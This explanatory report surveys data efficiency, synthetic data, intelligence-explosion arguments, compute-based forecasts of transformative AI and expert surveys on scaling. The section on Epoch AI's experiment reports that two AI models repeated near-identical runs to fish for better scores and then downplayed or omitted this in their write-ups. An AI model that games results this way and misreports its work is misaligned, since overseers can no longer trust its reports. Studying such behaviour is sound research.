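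Knowing what has made training more efficient so far can help reduce the data it needs. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select pages from a far larger collection. Because the training data varied, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss.

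Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so a new dataset helped old recipes about as much as new ones. The sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

Their largest runs used two million times less compute than GPT-4, so the balance could be quite different at full scale. Filtering helps small models most, while better recipes may help mainly by keeping large runs stable. The company Magic similarly found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones.

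In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from small transformers and could account for less than a tenfold gain. From the literature, they estimated that improvements they didn't test added less than another factor of ten.

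Most of the rest seems to come from changes whose value grows with compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older recurrent design, at reaching a modest loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, all the changes together give a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data account for 88 per cent of that gain. The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

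*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) infers efficiency from the benchmark scores of published models and gets higher estimates, with wide intervals. The estimates below are converted to annual rates.

| Estimate | Basis | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, recipes | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.2 times |
| Patel and Han, data | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small models, 2012–2023 | At most 1.5 times |
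| Ho and colleagues | Published models, 2012–2023 | 2.5 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Published models' benchmark scores | 4 to 8 times |

The studies of published models give higher rates than the controlled experiments on small ones. This would be expected if many improvements help only at scale, but it is also harder to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets in studies of published models.

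Magic reports a much faster recent gain. The company says its recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight base models, and that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on private code with about a fiftieth of the compute. After a short RL run, a larger Magic model solved 72 per cent of a private set of competition mathematics problems, against 65 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the lower loss seems to carry over to useful skills. Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to the network, optimiser, training objective and data. Some of the gain may come from specialising, since the company wants a model for programming and AI research and gives less weight to subjects such as local news and sport.

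None of these figures measures data efficiency directly. A recipe can save compute by training a smaller network on the same text, which doesn't help a developer who is running out of text. Magic doesn't give the token counts for its own models, so we can't tell how much of its gain comes from smaller networks and how much from using less text.

People also disagree about whether better data is an improvement in data supply or in method. In his June essay, Patel infers that data drives most of the progress, because competitors have caught up with the leaders quickly and can collect a stronger model's answers but not see its training tricks. But the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, considers the step from OpenWebText to newer web collections an algorithmic improvement. Researchers can find better filters by experimenting on GPUs, without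 hiring experts to write anything. On that view, much of the twelvefold gain comes from the kind of work that AI researchers could speed up. Filtering can't keep improving a fixed collection forever, though, and Patel and Han warn that pretraining progress could stall if synthetic data is a poor replacement for new text.

### Data that models make

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has wholly or partly written, and it is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

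Training on such text carelessly can cause model collapse, in which each generation of models loses some of the variety in the original data. Suppose one document in 10,000 explains a rare fact, and each new model trains on 10,000 documents written by the last one. The chance that none of them contains the fact is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%.$$

If each model learns only from text generated by the previous one, a fact missing from that text will be missing from every later model too. Common material survives, so the output becomes steadily more uniform. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments that found this effect, and others in which training on synthetic text led to worse scaling.

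They also describe how keeping human text in the mixture prevents it, by letting each generation relearn what the last one dropped. More varied synthetic text helps too. In mathematics, programming and games, a developer can check the output and discard the errors. A model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts can then produce a training set of only correct solutions, because the checker supplies information that the model lacked. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way, entirely from games against itself, using the rules to determine the winner. Checking an essay or a business plan is much harder, and the evidence for synthetic data is weaker there.

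Training on ordinary text can still be made more efficient. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes two methods. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write one document from another on a related subject, then used it to expand the original collection. On question answering, this gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement expected from 20 times as much distinct text. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of abstract moving patterns, each generated by a hidden rule. The model then learned from real text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, apparently because it had practised inferring rules from context.

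Synthetic data is already routine in the stages after pretraining. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains that it became reliable enough only once models were about as capable as GPT-4, and that training a frontier model now requires it.

RL environments are the other main substitute. An environment is a task together with a way to grade attempts at it, such as a program to rebuild and a set of tests for the copy. The developer needs these tasks and graders instead of text. The drawback is that the model learns little from each attempt, because a pass or a fail carries at most one bit, even if the attempt ran to thousands of tokens. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces SDPO, a method that also learns from written feedback, such as an error message explaining why a program crashed. The model uses this feedback to teach itself which parts of the attempt to change.

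### Would a data shortage stop an AI-driven acceleration?

Some forecasts expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of chips grows slowly. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that a data shortage would slow this process without stopping it. He thinks data could well delay the point at which AI can automate AI research, because skills learned through RL transfer poorly and developers may have to build environments for most parts of the job.

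Davidson sees no serious problem with the quantity of data once the explosion has begun, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. He does recognise that if many new methods work better only with more compute and data, progress could be half as fast when training compute stays constant, which might block the acceleration altogether. He classes this as a compute bottleneck. The results from Gundlach and colleagues make it a serious objection, since the two largest sources of past gains in their reconstruction both depended on scale.

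**Quality.** So far, developers have improved their data mainly by drawing on what people already know. They filter the web, pay experts to record their work, and build environments from real software. These methods can't make the data much better than the best human work. To go further, AI systems must create better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Davidson expects this to be possible but slower. If data accounts for as much of recent progress as Patel and Han's experiment suggests, forecasts that extrapolate the recent trend may depend heavily on data improvements that are about to get harder to make.

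Current models learned about transformers from millions of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI system invents a successor to the transformer, there will be no such material about it, and models that need many examples will understand the new method less well than the old one. Davidson calls this disadvantage the paradigm tax. Developers can address it by having AI systems write varied material about each invention, or by finding ways for models to learn from fewer examples.

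Davidson still expects acceleration because these delays apply at every stage. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so each is still faster than the last. This holds as long as the slowdown factor stays about the same. If that factor grew by half at each stage, each improvement would take about 18 months and the acceleration would vanish. Davidson argues that every new paradigm starts equally short of material, which is plausible for the paradigm tax. It is less clear that making better-than-human data stays equally hard as the data moves further from anything people can check. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

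After that, AI systems would still have to learn most of the world's jobs. Davidson argues that they will have invented a learner at least as sample-efficient as a person. A thousand workers in each occupation could then supply about 300 years of experience by wearing cameras for four months. He considers companies' reluctance to share their data a bigger uncertainty, though he expects competition to gradually reduce that reluctance.

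Sceptics of such a learner often point out that trained networks transfer poorly to new tasks. Davidson replies that learning methods transfer much better than the networks they produce. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method produced networks that mastered each game, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. This is a good reason to expect an efficient learner developed on digital tasks to work elsewhere. Davidson's case that AI systems will find such a learner rests instead on the human example and the number of promising approaches. He is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human sample efficiency.

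### Can models invent a better training method yet?

Epoch AI has tested a small version of that claim. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a new method for the training that follows pretraining. The experiment compared their methods with SDPO, which was published too recently to be in either model's training data. SDPO is a good comparison for Davidson's claim because it is designed to learn more from each attempt.

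GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and in a comparison at equal running time it achieved 15 per cent, apparently by copying techniques it already knew. Fable 5's method achieved 2 per cent, according to Owen's full report. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own.

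GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did not match the original result, even though their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Neither did Fable 5 when it had the paper's text. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. This fits the paradigm tax, since the models had at most a little material about the new method and struggled to use it. But the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a general weakness at carrying out long research projects.

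The result is evidence that models of mid-2026 could not yet start the process Davidson describes. It is much weaker evidence against his prediction, which concerns systems that are far better at research and run many searches in parallel. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. Their test also covers only one invention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds that agents lack creativity and judgement. It suggests that even if training fixes this, the need for data from real-world experiments could become the next constraint.

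Epoch AI plans to expand the test and repeat it. Each new model's training data will include more of the methods that earlier models had to invent, so every round needs a discovery too recent to be in that data.

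## How training requirements enter forecasts of human-level AI

Epoch AI's experiment measured what models could do in mid-2026. Forecasters also need a measure of how far models still have to go, and several well-known forecasts use training compute. They estimate the effective compute $R$ needed to train a human-level system, project how fast effective compute will grow from its present level $C_0$, and read off the date when it reaches $R$. If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait in years is

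$$t = \frac{\ln(R/C_0)}{\ln g}.$$

If the resources available for training grow tenfold each year, they will reach a requirement a million times today's level in six years. Making the requirement a thousand times larger adds three years, while slowing growth to fourfold a year adds about four to the original six. A modest error in the growth rate can therefore change the forecast as much as a thousandfold error in the requirement.

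### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The main version of the forecast, often called Bio Anchors, starts from the human brain and uses the formula

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

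$F$ is the computation a model does per subjective second, which is the time in which it takes in as much as a person would in one second. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. $H$ is the horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change improved or worsened the model.

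Cotra estimates that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and assumes that a human-designed system would need ten times as much, so $F = 10^{16}$. Existing networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and a model would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second to match human speech, reading and reactions. From these ranges, Cotra estimates that the model would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $K = 1{,}700$, the value in one of Cotra's worked examples, a model of that size needs about $6.5 \times 10^{14}$ training examples.

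Horizon length, $H$, then multiplies the compute needed for training. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, so $H$ can be as low as one second. If the model must learn something whose results appear only after a year, $H$ is about 30 million seconds. Cotra split the range into three bands and added three estimates that use biology in other ways.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
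|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a brain's first 32 years | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, $H$ up to 17 minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, $H$ of years | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, $H$ from 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, $H$ from 9 hours to 32 years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
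| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The last 10 per cent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. That anchor is based on $10^{21}$ worm-like animals alive at any time, each doing $10^4$ FLOP per second for $10^{16}$ seconds. The lifetime anchor starts at only $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra raised it about a thousandfold because artificial learners need far more data than people, and adjusted it further because companies could already afford the lowest figures in the range and had not produced TAI.

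All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years and the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. Together these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. The median date for TAI was 2052, with an 8 per cent chance before 2030 and 78 per cent before 2100.

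### The dispute over horizon length

Cotra called horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty. Moving from the middle of the short-horizon range to the middle of the long-horizon range multiplies the required training compute by a million.

The case for a long horizon rests on the human ability to learn new skills quickly. A transformative model would probably need this ability, which SGD lacks. Cotra's best guess was that developers would use SGD to find a model with a better learning process of its own, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution tuned human learning over generations that lasted months or years, so it may take that long to see which of two candidate models learns better.

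Cotra also gave several reasons why the horizon might be shorter. People can reward behaviour before its benefits arrive, as parents do when they praise a child for finishing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-term lessons may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota was trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about 20. It still beat strong human players because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

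One of Cotra's calculations shows how uncertain the average horizon is. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the training data goes to skills that play out over one second, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is then about 15 minutes if $q$ is 0.8 and 4.4 years if $q$ is 0.2.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* points out that the scaling exponents researchers have measured on different tasks often differ greatly, and that many are probably wrong even though expert teams ran the experiments. It concludes that a task's horizon length is hard to measure, and expresses doubt that the concept is useful for forecasting.

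Cotra's horizon is how long feedback takes during training, which can be much shorter than the tasks a trained model completes. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, instead goes by the length of the tasks, and argues that the shortest horizons are refuted because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are not yet AGI. But developers train models mostly to predict the next token, and some of those models now finish hours of work, which is evidence for a short horizon. The RL stage makes this evidence less clear-cut, since a reward there may arrive only after thousands of tokens.

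Meta-learning also looks less demanding than Cotra feared. Ou reports that the latest models improve with practice at board games almost as much as people do, and nobody is known to have trained these models on year-long episodes. However, improving over ten rounds of a board game is still far from learning a profession.

### How much the data exponent matters

The Chinchilla experiments found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 1 instead of 0.8. For a model of $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, this multiplies the data by

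$$\left(3 \times 10^{14}\right)^{0.2} \approx 790.$$

This calculation keeps $K$ fixed, so the old and new formulas agree for a model with a single parameter. It makes more sense to have them agree at a size that researchers have trained, such as GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. The larger exponent then multiplies the data by only $1{,}714^{0.2}$, or about 4.4.

Jacob Hilton made a similar calculation in the comments on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 forum post by nostalgebraist about the Chinchilla paper of the same name. He found that the new exponent raises the requirement tenfold for a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time. Similarly, Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter implies $6 \times 10^{15}$ tokens for Cotra's model, about nine times the original estimate.

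The table converts these multiples into delays and compares them with the effects of changing the horizon length and of training requirements that grow exponentially with problem size.

| Change | Requirement multiplied by | Delay at fourfold annual growth | Delay at tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1.0, $K$ fixed | 790 | 4.8 years | 2.9 years |
| $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1.0, formulas agree at GPT-3's size | 4.4 | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
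| Horizon from 32 seconds to one year | $10^{6}$ | 10 years | 6 years |
| Problem size $d$ up by 100, cost $2^d$ | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 50 years | 30 years |

Even the most pessimistic reading of the exponent adds only about five years to the forecast. In the last row, each further increase of 100 in $d$ adds another 30 or 50 years, and neither growth rate could last that long. Spending would reach the largest plausible share of the world economy well before then.

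The formula also doesn't account for whether enough data exists. Chinchilla's ratio requires $6 \times 10^{15}$ tokens, twenty times the 300 trillion tokens of useful public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate exist. Cotra's model assumes that developers can find or generate the data and includes the compute needed to process it.

### Why the dates came out too late

By 2022 Cotra had moved the expected date to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten traces most of the original error to the growth rate. Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year in the early 2020s, while later data from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold. Over six years that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

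Cotra came close on spending and on the price of compute but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, forecasting 1.3-fold improvement a year when the actual rate was about threefold. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and openly described the algorithmic estimate as the part of the forecast that had received the least work. That study measured how much less compute newer methods needed to match a 2012 result, and progress on such easy targets turned out to be much slower than at the frontier.

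The formula for $t$ gives 20 years to go from GPT-3's $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to the medium-horizon median of $3 \times 10^{34}$ at 3.6-fold annual growth, and 11 years at 10.7-fold, which moves the date from 2040 to 2031. In 2025, John Crox did a fuller version of this calculation with a later model by Tom Davidson, which builds on Cotra's and allows for AI speeding up AI research. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the model's estimated date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

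The threefold rate could also fall if growth in chips or spending slowed, because many of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues studied depend on scale. The slowdown would then reduce growth in effective compute both directly and through the lower rate.

The anchors can also be compared with current models. McCandlish puts most Claude models of 2026 at less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Adjusted for six years of algorithmic gains at threefold a year, that is at most about $7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in 2020 terms, which is above the lifetime anchor and less than 1 per cent of the short-horizon median. These models are extremely useful, but they have not sped up economic growth tenfold, which is Cotra's definition of "transformative". So far the evidence counts somewhat against the lifetime anchor and is compatible with all the others.

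nostalgebraist pointed out that Chinchilla pushes back the date of TAI in Bio Anchors, even though it showed how to get better results from the same compute, which ought to bring TAI closer. This happens because Bio Anchors assumes that TAI needs a model that takes as much compute to run as a brain, and Chinchilla implies that a model of that size needs more training data. The forecast doesn't account for a smaller model doing the same work.

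### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach compares a model's writing with a human expert's, rather than comparing the model with a brain. It builds on an idea from *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, which used scaling laws to predict when language models would perform at a human level. The reasoning is that a model can do an expert's job if nobody can tell its scientific papers from the expert's.

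Scaling laws enter through the removable loss, $L - E$. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely an expert would be to write each next token, and how likely the model would be. As the judge reads a text by an expert, each token raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the expert by $L - E$ on average. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge therefore needs about

$$k = \frac{\ln 100}{L - E} \text{ tokens.}$$

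At $5.76 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the corrected Chinchilla fit gives a removable loss of 0.104, so the ideal judge needs 44 tokens. Epoch AI's staff guessed that a human judge would need about 53 times as many, or around 2,300.

Epoch AI then had to choose the length of text that the model must be able to fake. Its 80 per cent interval runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and a typical scientific paper has about 5,600. For 21,000 tokens, near the middle of that interval on a log scale, the removable loss must fall to 0.012. With the corrected fit, reaching that loss takes about $10^{30}$ FLOP and 1.7 quadrillion training tokens, more than five times the stock of useful public text.

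The compute estimate depends heavily on the chosen text length. Making the text ten times longer requires cutting the reducible loss to a tenth, which takes about 400,000 times the compute under the Chinchilla exponents as corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues. With the original exponents, which Epoch AI used, the factor is more than three million.

Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound, because imitating people token by token is probably not the most efficient way to automate their work. A model that checks its own reasoning might produce a sound proof long before it could copy a mathematician's style. To allow for this, Epoch AI shifted its estimates down towards $10^{25}$ FLOP. With the January 2024 settings, the median date for transformative AI was 2029 and the chance by 2050 was 85 per cent. Epoch AI presented these figures as the output of an extrapolation, not as its overall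 view.

The bound holds only if the scaling law continues far beyond the models used to fit it, and if a law fitted to web text also describes scientific writing. It also depends on the assumption that imitating a finished paper requires the skill to do the research. A paper leaves out the failed experiments and much of the thinking, so a model could learn to write convincing papers about results that nobody obtained. The ideal judge would detect these papers only if it knew which results were real.

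### Extrapolating results: METR's time horizons

Some forecasts do not use a compute requirement. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent may finish them in minutes. This measure is unrelated to Cotra's horizon length.

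From 2019, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR revised its estimates in 2026 using more long tasks and found faster recent growth, with the time horizon doubling every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and every three months for those released in 2025 alone. The last column shows how long the time horizon would take to grow from an eight-hour working day to a 167-hour working month at each rate.

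| Doubling time | Growth per year | From a day to a month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 31 months |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 18 months |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 13 months |

Extrapolating the trend assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue. Suppose the time horizon grows as a power of effective compute. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months, each doubling takes about four times the effective compute. If growth in effective compute slowed to fourfold a year, the doubling time would lengthen to 12 months, and at 2.5-fold it would be about 18 months. A shortage of data would also lengthen the doubling time, by reducing how much each extra unit of compute extends the horizon.

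The recent acceleration may be temporary even without a shortage. When the RL stage uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a developer can expand it a hundredfold while roughly doubling total training compute. After that, RL compute can grow no faster than total training compute. If time horizons doubled every four months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven months, they would remain about six times longer than the old trend predicts, or about 18 months ahead of it.

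METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they need little knowledge of a particular company or project. A one-month horizon on such tasks would not mean that a model could replace a person for a month.

### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the AI Futures Model, which combines the two methods. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The forecasters choose a time horizon that an Automated Coder would need and use METR's trend to convert it into effective compute.

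The model then simulates how fast effective compute grows. Companies buy more chips, and research makes each chip more useful. Research depends on human researchers, on AI that helps them write code, and on compute for experiments. Better AI speeds up research and so leads to better AI, but scarce experimental compute limits the gain. With one forecaster's median settings, AI was speeding up software research by a factor of only about 1.1 at the end of 2025. The model put full coding automation three to five years later than the same group's previous model, published with its scenario *AI 2027*. An important reason was that the group now expected a smaller early speed-up.

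The date can move by more than a decade depending on how much extra effective compute each doubling of the time horizon is assumed to take compared with the one before, and few measurements bear on this assumption. If every doubling takes the same factor increase in effective compute, the December 2025 version puts the Automated Coder in 2042. The forecasters expected later doublings to be easier, for instance because an agent that can recover from its mistakes over a week may need little more skill to do so over a month. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029.

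The forecasters treat data less explicitly. They use their judgement to allow for a possible shortage, partly by making later doublings harder and partly by moving their final dates back. A reader who expects a severe shortage would therefore have to adjust the model by hand.

By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland had made a similar change. A later 2026 update added evidence on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up research, and shortened the forecast slightly.

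### After METR's assessment of November 2026

In November 2026 METR published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The main result, according to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), was that progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast. METR guessed that AI caused most of the increase. Growth in training compute had not sped up over the same period.

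Davidson shifted his view strongly towards AI fully automating AI research sooner. If AI already speeds up research more than he had expected, full automation is closer, and developers are also approaching it faster.

He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three links. The first is that more capable models supply more research labour. This link looks much stronger to him than before, because about two years' worth of gains on a capability index produced a very large increase in labour. The second is that more labour produces more research even if compute for experiments grows no faster. He updated only slightly on this link, because a doubled pace is evidence against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute, but compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. The third is that more research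 produces more capable models, and he now thinks this link is a bit stronger than before.

METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the following 12 months, but it was not confident that there were none. Anthropic had redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson says he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project seemed in its own update.

The assessment covers one company, so a doubled pace there doesn't show how fast the whole field is moving. It is still better evidence about AI-assisted research than the forecasters had in 2025, when they had to infer the speed-up from very small effects.

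### Where an exponential barrier would appear

None of these forecasts has a variable for problem size, so a training requirement that grows as $2^d$ can enter them only indirectly.

In Bio Anchors, an exponential training requirement would fall mainly within the 10 per cent that Cotra reserves for requirements above the evolution anchor, where the model assumes no TAI this century. That share is a fixed judgement, so finding more parity-like tasks in experiments would not change it unless someone revised it. The horizon length $H$ doesn't account for exponential growth either, because estimated training compute rises only in proportion to $H$. When only final answers are rewarded, the number of attempts an unreliable model needs per success grows exponentially with the number of steps, so doubling a task's length can far more than double the compute required. Cotra's formula is much more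 accurate for a model that rarely gets a step wrong.

The evolution anchor adds a compute estimate to Guerzhoy's argument from human origins. Unless evolution was extraordinarily lucky, at least one route to human abilities requires no more than about $10^{41}$ FLOP. SGD may still be unable to follow any route that takes a feasible amount of compute.

The Direct Approach could miss an exponential barrier. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a hidden parity that no model in the scaling experiments has learned. Guessing between two answers gives a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, on that token, which adds only 0.00007 to the average loss. Because this part of the loss is constant across the models, the fit includes it in the irreducible loss. The method then treats a learnable rule as random noise and underestimates the compute needed to imitate an expert who knows the rule.

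METR's trend would show a barrier if the tasks contained one. If each extra hour of task length doubled the effective compute required, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would add only 3.3 hours a year. Going from 8 hours to 16 would then take 2.4 years and going from 16 to 32 would take 4.8, so the line would visibly flatten on a chart with a logarithmic scale for the horizon. But METR can include only tasks that people have completed and timed. An unsolved research problem has no human completion time, so models could be stuck on original research while the line stayed straight.

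The AI Futures Model has the same limitation, because it takes its requirement for the Automated Coder from time horizons. Forecasters can represent a barrier in the model by making each doubling of the time horizon harder than the last, if they see a reason to change that setting. Faster research could also find a different method that removes a barrier, as Gaussian elimination does for parities with correct labels.

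## What experts conclude about scaling

Forecasters rely mostly on judgement to allow for data shortages and unknown barriers. Other researchers' judgements about scaling vary widely, partly because surveys have covered different questions.

### The AAAI survey

The most quoted result comes from a panel of 24 researchers who surveyed the community of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

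About two thirds of the survey's 475 respondents worked mainly in universities, and a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent answered those on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI systems with bodies. The 76 per cent figure therefore probably describes fewer than 475 people, although Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applies it to all of them. If only 31 per cent answered the AGI questions, that would be 147 people and a sampling error of about seven points, too small to change the result. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people with strong views on AGI may have been keener to answer. Only 19 per cent of respondents, about 90 people, worked mainly in corporate research, where some people see models before their release.

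"Current approaches" could mean pretraining alone, or it could include the RL stage and long chains of thought. Live Science narrows the phrase to large language models, while *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* describes it as adding computing power and data to current models. The question is about a method rather than a date, so someone who expected one more invention next year and AGI the year after could consistently answer "very unlikely".

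The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the panel's reasons for doubt. Current systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot learn continuously, and lack the structured memory of events that people have. They are also weak at causal reasoning and at dealing with the physical world. A scaling exponent doesn't show whether more training would supply these abilities. Some have improved since the survey, including finishing long tasks and learning from practice.

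Many respondents expected the missing part to be symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. Asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would need, 61.8 per cent of those who answered said half or more. But it is unclear how to measure this share. If a language model writes and runs a program, the program is symbolic, though the model may have learned to write it through ordinary training. One researcher could count that system as a success for scaling and another as a hybrid.

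### What counts as human-level

Live Science defines AGI as the point at which machines learn at least as effectively as people. A model would not meet that definition if it could do every job only after reading 100,000 times as much text as a person does. It might meet the definition given by zohaibahd, which requires only that systems match or surpass human cognition.

AI Impacts, a research project that surveys authors from leading machine-learning conferences, has measured how much the definition affects forecasts. It asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the dates by which respondents as a group gave each a 50 per cent chance.

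| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. The wording changed the answer by far more than the 13 years the task date moved between 2022 and 2023. People may picture a list of separate problems when they read "task" and a whole doctor or teacher when they read "occupation".

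The 2023 respondents also gave a 25 per cent chance that machines would master every task by the early 2030s, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. This doesn't conflict with the AAAI result, because AI Impacts did not ask whether present methods would be enough.

In autumn 2023, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* used a third wording. It asked experts and analysts whether there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had arrived, and the 231 who answered were nearly evenly split. This test is stricter in one respect, since scientists could still dispute the definition of AGI long after machines had taken over most work.

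### The AI100 report

The newest panel assessment is the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University published on 10 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the 12-person panel, chaired by the Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge, credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. The panel now sees a shortage of new high-quality data and the excessive cost of compute for the largest models as constraints. It expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning.

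*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises the panel's findings and says the constraints on scaling are "shifting the frontier" towards reasoning and computation at the time of use. The panel adds that if the present pace continues, the next five years should bring as many surprises as the last five. It predicts a change in how developers make progress but leaves open whether progress will slow.

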